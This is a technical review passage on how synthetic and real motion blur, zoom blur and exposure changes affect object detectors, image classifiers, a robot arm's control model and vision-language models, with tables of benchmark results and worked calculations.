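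Better training also seems to help less with zoom blur, as one would expect if some of the errors come from the reference boxes. *WiSE-OD* compares six versions of a detector, whose scores ranged from 20 to 51 on motion blur, but none scored much above 16 on zoom blur. On Cityscapes-C, SoMA beat frozen DINOv2 by about 9 points on both clean and brightened pictures, 5 points on motion blur and only 1 point on zoom blur.

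Displacement is only part of the explanation, because zoom blur is probably also stronger on these benchmarks than on ImageNet-C. Its settings are magnification factors, so the smears lengthen in proportion to the picture. At the strongest setting, the longest horizontal smear is 34 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide and 96 pixels in a COCO photograph 640 pixels wide. The YAMLE code keeps motion blur at the same number of pixels whatever the size of the picture. If the detection benchmarks do the same, motion blur becomes relatively milder in large pictures while zoom blur does not. That would help explain the scores on Cityscapes-C, whose frames are 2048 pixels wide.

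A direct test would be to enlarge every reference box about the image centre by the average magnification and score the same detections again. Any points regained would have been lost to mismatched box positions, and the rest of the loss would come from objects the detector failed to recognise. Sayed and Brostow ran a similar test for motion blur.

### Five remedies for motion blur

Sayed and Brostow suspected five causes for detectors' failures on blurred pictures, and matched each with a remedy:

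- The picture may be too blurred to use, so they deblurred it with a neural network before detection.
- Blur removes more texture along the direction of motion than across it. They shrank the picture along the blur's main axes to even this out, then stretched the backbone's features back. They call this squinting, and gave the program the true blur kernel.
- The test pictures may differ too much from the training pictures. They tried AugMix during training and, separately, re-estimated the normalisation statistics from each test picture.
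- The reference boxes may be wrong for a blurred picture, so they corrected them.
- Camera motion may be several problems instead of one, so they trained separate networks for different kinds of blur.

They tested these remedies on COCO photographs with artificial camera shake, starting from the standard Faster R-CNN. The full camera path was 96 long, presumably in pixels. The networks trained on blur used a mixture of one-tenth sharp pictures and nine-tenths blurred ones, except for the specialised networks, which had their own mixtures. The table gives mAP at the 0.5 threshold, with exposure as a fraction of the full path.

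| Method | Sharp | 1/25 | 1/10 | 1/5 | 1/2 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified detector | 58.5 | 51.0 | 32.6 | 15.8 | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| Deblurring first | 55.5 | 49.2 | 42.1 | 30.3 | 12.7 | 6.3 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 52.1 | 46.5 | 31.3 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| AugMix | 59.3 | 53.1 | 38.1 | 20.7 | 13.6 | 8.2 |
| Trained on blur | 56.5 | 54.9 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 37.6 | 31.4 |
| Trained on blur, with squinting | 55.7 | 54.3 | 51.8 | 46.2 | 37.2 | 31.4 |
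| Specialised networks | 58.6 | 56.6 | 53.8 | 47.7 | 40.2 | 35.9 |

The unmodified detector lost almost half its score when the blur covered just one tenth of the full path. Training on blurred images helped by far the most, as it had for classifiers in 2016. It recovered 27 of the 54 points lost at the longest exposure, but lowered the score on sharp pictures by 2 points.

Squinting gave no further improvement, even with perfect knowledge of the blur, so uneven texture is either a minor cause or one that squinting doesn't correct. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics had clearly helped classifiers on ImageNet-C, even with a single picture, but here it lowered the detector's score by 6 points on sharp pictures and barely raised it on blurred ones. Statistics from 2,048 blurred training pictures did no better. Signals that are too strong or too weak therefore do not seem to be the main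 problem, at least for this detector.

AugMix helped a little, but only in its full form, which shifts and rotates copies of a picture before blending them. A version that changed only colours and intensities left the scores on blurred pictures almost unchanged (4.5 at the longest exposure). Mintun and colleagues found the same difference in classifiers, where blends of shifted copies acted like motion blur.

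The specialised networks did best overall. One handled sharp and slightly blurred pictures, and three others handled long exposures, each for one kind of camera shake. A small classifier chose which network to use for each picture, with 93% accuracy. This arrangement avoided the usual drop in performance on sharp pictures, unlike networks trained only on long exposures, one of which scored just 14.8 on such pictures.

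Vasiljevic and colleagues found that mixing kinds of blur in training worked well for classification, and Sayed and Brostow note that their own result is the opposite. The two findings may be compatible, because the mixed network was close to the specialists at moderate exposures. The specialists' advantage grew to 4.6 points only at the longest exposure, where the smears were far longer than any in Vasiljevic and colleagues' 2016 experiment.

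### Centring the blur and enlarging the boxes

Suppose an object 40 pixels wide moves 30 pixels to the right during the exposure, and an annotator has drawn a box around its starting position. The object's average position is 15 pixels further right. A box there shares 25 pixels of width with the annotator's box, out of a combined 55. This overlap of 0.45 is too low for the benchmark, which counts a sensible detection as wrong. Training also penalizes the detector for placing its box over the middle of the smear.

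According to Sayed and Brostow, the motion blur in COCO-C can shift objects without moving their bounding boxes. They correct this by moving each blur kernel so that its centre of mass lies at the origin. The blur is then centred on the object's original position, so a box around the object's average position matches the annotator's box again.

The paper reports that training without centred kernels lowers scores by up to 8 to 10 points under the worst blur. The scores in its supplement show a smaller difference. At the longest exposure, a network trained on uncentred blur scored 25.7, which was 5.7 points below the one trained on centred blur, and the largest difference at any exposure was 6.6 points. The supplement lists identical scores for all three kinds of camera shake, which suggests that they are averages. The loss for one kind of shake could well be larger than the average.

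The network trained with uncentred blur kernels scored the same whether or not the test kernels were centred. Sayed and Brostow infer that it had learned to place boxes only approximately, because its training boxes had been off by random amounts.

Centring corrects the position of the box but not its size. In the example, the blurred object is 70 pixels wide and the box only 40. Sayed and Brostow therefore also tried boxes that cover every place the object occupied during the exposure. Let x and y be the top left corner of the original box, and w and h its width and height. If the centred kernel reaches from x⁻ to x⁺ horizontally and from y⁻ to y⁺ vertically, the enlarged box has

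- x̂ = x − |x⁻| and ŷ = y − |y⁻|,
- ŵ = w + |x⁻| + |x⁺| and ĥ = h + |y⁻| + |y⁺|.

For the 40-pixel object, the centred kernel reaches 15 pixels to each side, so the enlarged box starts 15 pixels further left and is 70 pixels wide. Its overlap with the original box is 40/70, or 0.57. If the object moves further than its own width, the overlap falls below 0.5, and a prediction that exactly matches one box counts as wrong when scored against the other.

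Enlarging the boxes in both training and testing raised the blur-trained detector's score at the longest exposure from 31.4 to 38.4, and the specialised networks' score from 35.9 to 43.8. Some of this gain comes from the scoring, because the same position error reduces overlap less when the box is larger. A sideways error of 10 pixels leaves an overlap of 0.60 for a box 40 pixels wide and 0.82 for one 100 pixels wide.

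The right box depends on its use. A robot that must avoid an object may need the whole area the object passed through. A program that tracks an object between frames needs the object's position at the end of the exposure, which neither the centred box nor the enlarged one gives.

### Missed objects and misplaced boxes

Scoring against both sets of boxes helps to separate failures to detect an object from differences in where its box is drawn. If the unmodified detector had found the blurred objects but drawn its boxes around the whole smears, scoring it against the enlarged boxes should have raised its results considerably. Its score rose only from 4.6 to 5.2 at the longest exposure, and from 15.8 to 16.5 at one fifth of the path. Most of its failures under motion blur must therefore be missed objects, wrong labels, or boxes too inaccurate to match either set.

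Training on uncentred blur also supports the conclusion that recognising the blurred object was a larger problem than placing the box in these tests. Even with misplaced boxes, this training recovered 21 of the 54 points lost at the longest exposure, and centring the kernels recovered about 6 more. The balance may differ for COCO-C's zoom blur, because the displacement grows with distance from the centre and the benchmark doesn't correct for it.

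An earlier paper, *DeblurGAN* (2017), introduced a program that removes motion blur and tested the detector YOLO on traffic scenes before and after deblurring. Precision was generally higher on the blurred pictures, partly because YOLO no longer detected the smaller objects. A detector that reports only large, obvious objects makes fewer false detections but misses more of what is in the scene.

### Blurred video and paired cameras

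Sayed and Brostow also tested their networks on blur from real movement. GOPRO and REDS contain blurred frames made by averaging sharp frames from high-frame-rate video. RealBlur contains pairs of photographs taken at the same moment by two cameras with linked shutters, one using a short exposure and the other a long one. The table gives mAP at the 0.5 threshold, first on the sharp pictures and then on the blurred ones. In the last row, the network for short exposures was also trained with AugMix's colour changes.

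| Method | GOPRO | RealBlur | REDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified detector | 35.9 → 19.6 | 42.4 → 29.0 | 42.0 → 24.4 |
| Deblurring first | 10.6 → 2.2 | 31.5 → 28.8 | 40.6 → 31.8 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 31.8 → 16.7 | 38.5 → 27.2 | 36.0 → 22.2 |
| Trained on blur | 32.4 → 26.5 | 40.9 → 35.6 | 37.0 → 29.2 |
| Specialised networks | 34.8 → 27.1 | 42.9 → 35.3 | 40.1 → 31.5 |
| Specialised, with colour changes | 34.9 → 28.2 | 43.2 → 36.4 | 39.9 → 32.6 |

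Blur lowered the unmodified detector's score by 13 to 18 points. As a share of the score, this loss was between those caused by the two shortest artificial exposures. The networks in the last row were trained only on artificial blur but recovered about half of the loss on each collection, so artificial shake is evidently realistic enough to be useful in training.

Deblurring raised the score on REDS by more than 7 points, made no difference on RealBlur and failed badly on GOPRO. The GOPRO result seems more likely to come from a technical fault in the test than from a real weakness in deblurring, though the paper doesn't mention a fault. The deblurring network was trained on GOPRO video and should have done well there, but even the score on sharp frames fell from 35.9 to 10.6. When Sayed and Brostow made a second set of blurred frames from the same videos to test the enlarged boxes, deblurring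 raised the unmodified detector's score from 22.3 to 26.7 and barely affected the sharp frames.

On the COCO photographs, deblurring was most useful at intermediate exposures. It nearly doubled the score at one fifth of the path but hardly helped at the full path, where too little detail may have survived to restore. It was never as good as training on blur, and it made processing about 12 times slower, which matters for a robot that has to react at once. Deblurring pictures for a network already trained on blur worsened the results on COCO, probably because the restored pictures resembled neither the sharp nor the blurred ones in its training.

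None of the three collections included annotated boxes. Sayed and Brostow ran a more accurate detector, DetectoRS, on the sharp pictures and treated its confident detections as correct. *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (2022) describes the same approach for REDS, using boxes from a Faster R-CNN on 270 pictures. The scores therefore measure agreement with another network. If DetectoRS missed a pedestrian, a detector that found one there would lose points. The drop from sharp to blurred pictures is more reliable than either score alone, because both versions of a picture share the same reference boxes.

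The boxes for GOPRO and REDS are also only roughly centred, because they come from the middle frame of each averaged sequence. If an object speeds up or slows down, its blur extends farther on one side of its middle-frame position than on the other.

### Newer detectors and a mild motion blur

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that newer detectors (YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR) also lost accuracy steadily on COCO as mixed corruptions became more severe. Corruptions from robustness benchmarks generally did more harm than distortions from image-quality research, which is consistent with the milder blur settings used in image-quality research.

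Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) appear to disagree about motion blur. In *Robust Onion*, they compared 45 versions of six open-vocabulary detectors and classed motion blur as having a "minimal" effect, but they were describing the detectors' internal signals. They flattened these signals into a two-dimensional map, on which pictures with similar signals lie close together. Pictures distorted by simulated air turbulence formed their own cluster, while motion-blurred pictures mostly stayed among the clean ones.

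Accuracy still fell considerably. On COCO, motion blur lowered the detector GLIP-T from 46.6 to 29.6 mAP, a loss of 37%. Across all 45 versions, the losses ranged from about 16% to 50%. Turbulence was worse, lowering GLIP-T to 18.1 mAP, so motion blur was mild only by comparison. The map evidently misses changes that matter for detection. A picture's overall signals may hardly change when a detector loses a few small objects in it.

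The strength of the blur also matters, and Pathak and colleagues tested only one. In their tests, one of the larger versions of YOLO-World kept 60% of its clean score under motion blur. On COCO-C, Chhipa and colleagues found that YOLO-World kept 71% at severity 1, 44% at severity 2 and 7% at severity 5. A rough comparison suggests that the blur in the 2026 study by Pathak and colleagues lies between severities 1 and 2, if the different versions of YOLO-World react alike. That study did not test brightness shifts, so its results can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

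They found that the backbone largely determines how robust a detector is, as Michaelis and colleagues had suggested in 2019. The detector GLEE kept 62% of its score under motion blur with a ResNet-50 backbone and 84% with a large transformer, after the same stage of training. Detectors with similar backbones were affected similarly even when their heads and training data differed.

The distortions also reduced detection of large objects less than small ones, and detectors performed best when a picture contained only one or two objects. About 42% of the objects in COCO fit within 32 by 32 pixels, compared with about 10% in ODinW-13, a group of 13 smaller collections on which the same detectors looked much more robust. A 30-pixel smear covers almost the whole width of a 32-pixel object but blurs only the edges of one 300 pixels wide.

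## Blur in real photographs and on moving cameras

Most of the blur in the experiments so far came from a program that smeared a sharp picture. Blur from a camera often has several causes at once, may cover only part of the picture, and tends to come with other faults such as dim light and noise. A network's score on synthetic blur may therefore poorly predict how well it handles real blur.

### Training gains on real blurry photographs

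Hendrycks and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on Real Blurry Images, a set of photographs that came out of the camera already blurred. They compared the ordinary network with a larger one, ResNet-152, and with versions of ResNet-50 that used AugMix, adversarial training or style transfer (training on pictures repainted as paintings). The other versions used these methods:

- DeepAugment passes each training picture through a second network, built to enlarge or compress pictures, after randomly damaging that network's weights and internal signals. The picture comes out distorted.
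- Speckle noise adds noise that is stronger in brighter areas.
- Pretraining on ImageNet-21K gives the network about ten times as many pictures to learn from first.
- CBAM adds small modules that strengthen some of the network's internal signals and weaken others.

The table gives error rates in percent. The fourth column averages ImageNet-C's defocus, glass, motion and zoom blurs. The synthetic figures for ResNet-152 were converted from its published corruption errors (CEs).

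| Network | Motion blur | Zoom blur | Four synthetic blurs | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61 | 64 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 60 | 64 | 62 | 56.9 |
| Style transfer | 55 | 64 | 61 | 56.7 |
| CBAM | 56 | 61 | 62 | 56.5 |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 53 | 59 | 59 | 54.8 |
| AugMix | 46 | 51 | 54 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 52 | 59 | 58 | 54.3 |
| DeepAugment | 51 | 61 | 55 | 54.2 |
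| DeepAugment and AugMix | 39 | 48 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial training | 72 | 71 | 74 | 71.6 |

Networks that did better on synthetic blur generally did better on real blur too. The rank correlation between the last two columns is about 0.95, and Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that performance on ImageNet-C's blurs tracks performance on real ones. ResNet-50's error was also about the same on real blur as on synthetic motion blur, but that is partly luck, because the synthetic figure depends on how severe the benchmark's blurs are.

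The improvements were much smaller on real blur than on simulated blur. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error by 22 points on motion blur, 16 on zoom blur and only 7 on real blur. AugMix alone lowered it by 15 points on motion blur and 4 on real blur, and the 4-point improvement was no more than that from using the larger ResNet-152.

ResNet-152, pretraining and CBAM each kept roughly 70% of their average synthetic gain on the real photographs. Style transfer kept about half, DeepAugment a little less, and AugMix under 40%, with or without DeepAugment. Speckle noise also kept about 70%, but its gains were so small that rounding could change the figure a lot. Part of the gain from methods that distort the training pictures therefore seems specific to the synthetic benchmark. AugMix's blended copies resemble synthetic motion blur and, according to *Robustness and invariance properties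 of image classifiers* (2022), defocus blur, but they may resemble real blur less.

The gains may also be smaller because some of the errors have nothing to do with blur. A blurred photograph taken in a hurry at dusk may also be dark, noisy and badly framed, and a network trained to cope with blur would still get it wrong. To separate the two reasons, a researcher would need a sharp photograph of each scene as well as the blurred one.

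Style transfer lowered the error by 6 points on motion blur but didn't lower it on zoom blur. DeepAugment lowered it by 10 points on motion blur and 3 on zoom blur. Neither method deliberately moves objects around in the picture. AugMix, which blends in shifted and rotated copies, helped almost as much with zoom blur as with motion blur. This fits the suggestion that zoom blur is hard partly because it shifts parts of the image as well as smearing them. The score on real photographs can't confirm this or rule it out, because it combines all kinds of blur.

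The test also has no counterpart for brightness, so it doesn't measure how much harder real blur is for classifiers than a real change in brightness. It only supports the claim that real blur is hard for them.

### Blur that depends on distance

ImageNet-C smears every part of a picture by the same amount in its motion blur. That is roughly right for a camera that turns during the exposure, since turning shifts near and far objects about equally. If the camera travels, near objects move further across the picture. Suppose it moves sideways by a distance s. An object at distance Z then leaves a smear of

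F · s/Z pixels,

where F is the focal length of the lens measured in pixels. With F = 200 and a movement of 10 centimetres, an object 2 metres away leaves a smear of 10 pixels and one 10 metres away a smear of 2.

The same is true of zoom blur. If the camera moves straight ahead by s, a point at radius r from the picture's centre moves outward by

r · s/(Z − s) pixels.

Moving a camera 46 centimetres towards an object 2 metres away enlarges the object about 1.3 times, which matches the strongest zoom blur setting in ImageNet-C. A point on the object 80 pixels from the image centre leaves a smear of 24 pixels. A wall 10 metres away grows by only 5%, and a point on it at the same radius leaves a smear of about 4 pixels. ImageNet-C enlarges everything equally, so its zoom blur is more like the effect of turning a zoom ring than that of a camera moving quickly towards an object, which is the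 cause Hendrycks and Dietterich give. The strongest setting is also extreme. A person would have to walk briskly to cover 46 centimetres during a quarter-second exposure, and a car would have to travel at about 100 kilometres an hour to cover it in a sixtieth of a second.

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* creates blurs that follow this geometry. It uses the distance of each pixel to turn a photograph into a cloud of coloured points in space, moves a virtual camera through the cloud, and combines the views along the way. A program fills the gaps that appear where a near object had hidden what lay behind it. XY-motion blur comes from moving the camera mainly sideways or up and down, and Z-motion blur from moving it mainly forwards or backwards. For motion blur, the paper matches the strength of each of the five severities to that of the uniform version, as measured by average structural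 similarity (SSIM).

Most of the tests used networks that estimate the distance of each pixel or the direction that each surface faces. These networks were particularly sensitive to Z-motion blur. Training on the uniform, two-dimensional corruptions of ImageNet-C helped only partly. In a transformer that estimates surface directions, it lowered the average error by 10% on the two-dimensional corruptions (from 6.43 to 5.78, on the paper's scale) and by 3% on the three-dimensional ones (from 6.13 to 5.94). Adding more realistic, three-dimensional changes in camera motion, focus and lighting to the training lowered the error further on both types, to 5.32 on the two-dimensional corruptions and 5.42 on the three-dimensional ones.

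To test classifiers, the researchers applied the method to ImageNet and called the result ImageNet-3DCC. ImageNet photographs don't include distances, so another network estimated them. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix, rather than using either alone, improved results much more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC. This matches the pattern in the real photographs, although the comparison covers all the corruptions, not just blur.

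*A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) gives ResNet-50's average error at severity 5 as 82.4% on ImageNet-C and 69.2% on ImageNet-3DCC. The 12 corruptions in ImageNet-3DCC also include video compression, camera flash and reduced colour depth, so the lower figure doesn't mean that realistic blur is easier. Adapting the network by re-estimating its normalisation statistics lowered the error by 10 points on ImageNet-C but by only 2 on ImageNet-3DCC. Uneven blur could be part of the reason, because if a filter's outputs shrink to a quarter in the foreground and hardly at all in the background, no single mean and standard deviation can correct both.

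It remains uncertain how well the simulated camera motion matches real photographs. The researchers compared their simulated focus blur with that of Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for realistic visual effects, and found that a network's errors on the two versions correlated at 0.80. This check did not cover motion blur.

Real motion blur can also be confined to one moving object, such as a cyclist crossing a still street. In *BOCCHI*, Chen (2026) collected 633 photographs with such blur, taken with five makes of camera, and argues that averaging video frames does not reproduce it. *Subtle Motion Blur Detection and Segmentation from Static Image Artworks* (2026) adds that the "sharp" frames in collections made by averaging often contain some blur. If so, tests that compare a detector's scores on sharp and blurred frames slightly understate the harm.

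### Real changes of exposure, without motion

Researchers have also tested brightness with a real camera. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built ImageNet-ES by displaying 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 categories on a large screen in a dark room and taking 202,000 photographs of them. They switched two ceiling lamps on or off and varied three camera settings. The test set used shutter speeds of 1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second, ISO values of 250, 2000 and 16000, and apertures of f/5, f/9 and f/16.

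Neither the camera nor the screen moved, so a slow shutter made the picture brighter without blurring it. The experiment therefore isolates the effects of exposure. The table gives accuracy in percent. The second ResNet-50 was trained on more data than the first, using DeepAugment and AugMix. For OpenCLIP and DINOv2, the table shows the largest versions in the study.

| Network | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
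|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50, augmented | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2 | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

Averaged over all manual settings, ResNet-50 lost 36 points of accuracy, about as many as it loses to ImageNet-C's motion blur. At the worst settings, its accuracy was around 5%. Networks tolerate the moderate brightening in ImageNet-C, which leaves most edges visible, but other exposure changes can sharply reduce their accuracy.

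The manual settings are far more extreme than that. The slowest shutter speed lets in 250 times as much light as the fastest, the widest aperture lets in about ten times as much as the narrowest, and the highest ISO amplifies the signal 64 times as much as the lowest. Together they cover a range of about 160,000 to 1, so some photographs must be almost completely black and others almost completely white. High ISO also adds noise, which itself harms classifiers. The average over all settings is therefore a poor guide to everyday photographs, because people and cameras avoid the worst combinations.

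Surprisingly, automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting for ResNet-50. Baek and colleagues note that automatic exposure is designed to look good to people, and that the best exposure for a network can look too pale to a human eye. The set-up may also have contributed, since a glowing screen in a dark room can throw off a camera's light meter. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of objects that don't emit light. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes these objects as printed pictures, photographed under six kinds of lighting instead of two. Printed pictures also stay still, so neither collection shows how a slow shutter affects photographs of a moving scene.

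Gains from synthetic training were again unreliable. In a separate experiment, Baek and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on 1,000 pictures. Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to simpler changes of colour raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Replacing half the training pictures with real photographs from the dark room, without any of these changes, raised the ImageNet-ES score to 55.8%. On ImageNet-ES, the augmented ResNet-50 in the table did much better than the ordinary one, but it also had more training data, which may explain the difference.

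Switching off the lamps changed a network's accuracy by up to 18 points when the camera's settings were fixed, but by only 2 to 4 points with automatic exposure. Automatic exposure compensates for much of the change in light before the image reaches the network, but this adjustment has drawbacks of its own.

### Why dim light leads to blur

If the light in a scene falls to a fraction q of its original level, a camera can collect the same amount by lengthening the exposure from t to t/q. If the scene moves across the sensor at speed v, the length of the blur then grows from vt to vt/q, so halving the light doubles the blur.

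The camera can also keep the exposure short, but this lets in less light and makes the picture darker. Raising the ISO brightens the picture without adding any information. The number of photons (particles of light) that reach a pixel varies randomly. If a pixel collects n photons on average, the typical variation is √n, so the signal-to-noise ratio is n/√n = √n.

Suppose a scene moves at 500 pixels per second, the exposure is 1/500 of a second, and each pixel collects 1,600 photons. The light then falls to a sixteenth. The camera could respond in any of these ways:

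| Response | Exposure (seconds) | Smear (pixels) | Photons per pixel | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original light | 1/500 | 1 | 1,600 | 40 |
| Keep the exposure | 1/500 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Lengthen it 4 times | 1/125 | 4 | 400 | 20 |
| Lengthen it 16 times | 1/31 | 16 | 1,600 | 40 |

A wider aperture would let in more light without lengthening the smear, at some cost in focus, but every lens has a limit.

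ImageNet-C applies brightness, noise and motion blur separately, each to a clean picture. On a moving camera in dim light, a slower shutter makes the picture brighter and less noisy but adds motion blur. A network's tolerance of brightness shifts is therefore less useful than it appears if the camera slows its shutter in dim light. Engineers could make more use of that tolerance by setting the camera to favour short exposures and accept darker pictures, up to the point where noise or lost detail causes more mistakes than blur would.

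### A robot arm in dim light

Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *E-VLA*, tested both sides of this choice on a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. A vision-language-action model, which turns pictures and a written instruction into movements, controlled the arm. In the pick-and-place task, the arm had to grasp an object and drop it into a cup within one minute. In a second task, it had to sort two objects by colour. The researchers tried ten arrangements for each task and gave partial credit, for example for grasping an object without placing it.

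They also tried an event camera, which records each change in brightness at each pixel within microseconds instead of collecting light over an exposure. An added module called the event adapter fed these signals to the model along with the ordinary pictures. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Exposure (milliseconds) | Pick and place, pictures only | Pick and place, with events | Sorting, pictures only | Sorting, with events |
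|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.5 | 95 |
| 200 | 85 | 100 | 75 | 85 |
| 300 | 40 | 85 | 52.5 | 85 |
| 400 | 30 | 85 | 32.5 | 72.5 |
| 500 | 15 | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| 1000 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 32.5 |

With pictures alone, success at picking and placing fell from 100% with 100-millisecond exposures to 40% at 300 milliseconds and 0% at one second. The longer exposures changed more than blur, however. Zhai and colleagues adjusted the lighting together with the exposure, presumably dimming it so that long exposures didn't turn the pictures white. A one-second exposure also mixes the arm's current view with its view a second earlier, and the model plans about 1.3 seconds of movement from each picture, so some failures could come from delay. The model had also never trained on blurred pictures, and the 2016 experiments showed how much that matters.

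The results with events show that the model could have done the task at 300 milliseconds with better information from the same scene, but they leave open whether the blurred pictures still contained enough information for a model trained on blur.

In another test, Zhai and colleagues kept the exposure at 10 milliseconds and dimmed the light, measured in lux (the amount of light falling on a surface). Success at picking and placing with pictures alone fell from 100% at 75 lux to 80% at 40, 35% at 30 and 0% at 25. At 75 lux, most pixels were already below 20 on the scale from 0 to 255, so there was little brightness left to lose. A darkened picture can therefore be as useless as a badly blurred one, the opposite of what the mild effect of ImageNet-C's brightness shifts would suggest.

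In this case, a longer exposure would probably have been better, despite the added blur. At 20 lux, an exposure of 37.5 milliseconds collects as much light as 10 milliseconds at 75 lux, where the robot always succeeded. It is also well below 100 milliseconds, where blur still did not affect picking and placing. This estimate assumes that the arm moved in much the same way in both tests. A faster arm would favor shorter exposures.

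Altering the training pictures did little to make up for the missing light. The researchers darkened 80% of them and smeared them by 3 to 15 pixels, then repeated the low-light test. Average success rose only from 47.9% to 51.7%, and it was still zero at 20 lux. A different control model, π0.5, also failed at 20 lux. Adding events kept success at about 90%. Retraining helped much more in the 2016 blur experiments, probably because the blurred pictures still contained most of the information.

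### Skipping blurred frames

A moving robot can sometimes wait for a better picture. In *LOVON*, Peng, Cao and colleagues (2025) had walking robots approach a backpack, a chair or a person at 0.3 to 0.7 metres per second. The camera shook as the robots walked, and the YOLO-11 detector missed the target in many frames even though the target was in view.

To remedy this, they measured the sharpness of each frame and replaced blurred ones with the last clear one. They used the Laplacian, a filter that responds to edges and fine detail by comparing each pixel with its neighbours. If its output varies little across the picture, the frame is probably blurred. The replacement is slightly out of date, but at 0.7 metres per second and 15 frames per second, the robot moves less than 5 centimetres per frame.

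Brightness can cause errors in this filter. Like the earlier edge filter, the Laplacian is unaffected by a constant shift, but halving every intensity halves its output and cuts the variance to a quarter. A sharp frame from a dim corridor could therefore fall below the threshold, and the robot would discard it as blurred. Dividing the variance by the square of the frame's average intensity would correct for this, as long as noise doesn't dominate. Noise also varies from pixel to pixel, so in very dim light it could cause a blurred frame to be classified as sharp.

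## Vision-language models in 2026: VLM-RobustBench

A vision-language model (VLM) takes a picture and a written question and answers in text. Most VLMs combine an image encoder, usually a vision transformer, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, with a language model that processes those numbers together with the question. Blur affects the encoder, so VLMs may share the weaknesses of image classifiers, although the language model can sometimes produce the correct answer from the question alone, which may hide the damage.

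### Models, questions and settings

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. The main results come from the nine models that answered with a single letter. The other two are versions of Qwen3-VL that write out their reasoning before answering.

The questions came from two multiple-choice tests, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. MMBench questions are mostly about what a picture shows, while MMMU-Pro questions are university-level and have ten possible answers. To save computing time, the researchers drew a fifth of each test, 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. However, the published MMMU-Pro scores on clean pictures are all multiples of 1/324, so they are probably based on only 324 questions. If so, each question is worth about 0.3 points, and a difference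 of a point or two for a single model means little.

Saxena and colleagues changed the pictures in 49 ways. Seven changes, such as flipping the picture or inverting its colours, are either on or off. The other 42 have mild, medium and strong settings, which makes 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 settings in all. Many of the changes also appear in ImageNet-C, but the researchers chose their own strengths for them.

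| Change | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur: size of the kernel, in pixels | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| Zoom blur: zoom factor | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Glass blur: sigma of the smoothing | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Darkening: intensities multiplied by | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Brightening: intensities multiplied by | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

If a zoom factor of 0.10 means a largest magnification of 1.10, the strong zoom blur is about as strong as the mildest zoom blur in ImageNet-C. The brightness changes are more extreme. Strong darkening leaves a tenth of the original intensity, and strong brightening turns everything above 0.4 white.

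### Accuracy drop and relative corruption error

For each setting, Saxena and colleagues calculated the accuracy drop in percentage points:

Δ = Acc(clean) − Acc(changed).

They also asked every question without its picture. The visual gain is the accuracy that the clean picture adds, and the relative corruption error (RCE) is the share of this gain that a corruption removes:

VG = Acc(clean) − Acc(no picture),

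RCE = 100% · Δ/VG.

At an RCE of 100%, the model does no better with the corrupted picture than with none, and above 100% it does worse. (Hendrycks and Dietterich's Relative CE is a different measure, which divides by the damage to AlexNet.)

InternVL3.5-8B answered 89.1% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean pictures and 38.3% without pictures, a visual gain of 50.8 points. Strong zoom blur lowered its accuracy by 15.9 points, or 31% of that gain (the RCE). On MMMU-Pro, the same blur lowered its accuracy by only 12.3 points, but the visual gain was just 14.2 points, so the RCE was 87%. Averaged over the nine models, the RCE for strong zoom blur was 24.7% on MMBench and 77.6% on MMMU-Pro.

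RCE becomes unreliable when a model gains little from the pictures. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from the pictures, or about 23 questions. Its average RCE over all settings was −6.8%, which would mean that corrupting the pictures slightly helped.

### Zoom blur, motion blur and brightness

The table shows how many points each model family loses on MMBench under strong image changes. A dash means the paper does not list the figure. Upsampling enlarges the picture, and the other changes are of types that ImageNet-C also includes.

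| Strong change | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.4 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| Motion blur | – | 7.3 | – | – |
| Glass blur | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| JPEG compression | 0.3 | 0.6 | – | – |

Zoom blur was on average the third most harmful of the 42 strong corruptions. Individual models lost between 9.4 points (Molmo2-8B) and 15.9 points (InternVL3.5-8B). Larger models did not always lose less, since Qwen3-VL-8B lost 12.3 points and the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B lost 9.6. On MMMU-Pro, models lost between 4.6 and 13.9 points under strong zoom blur.

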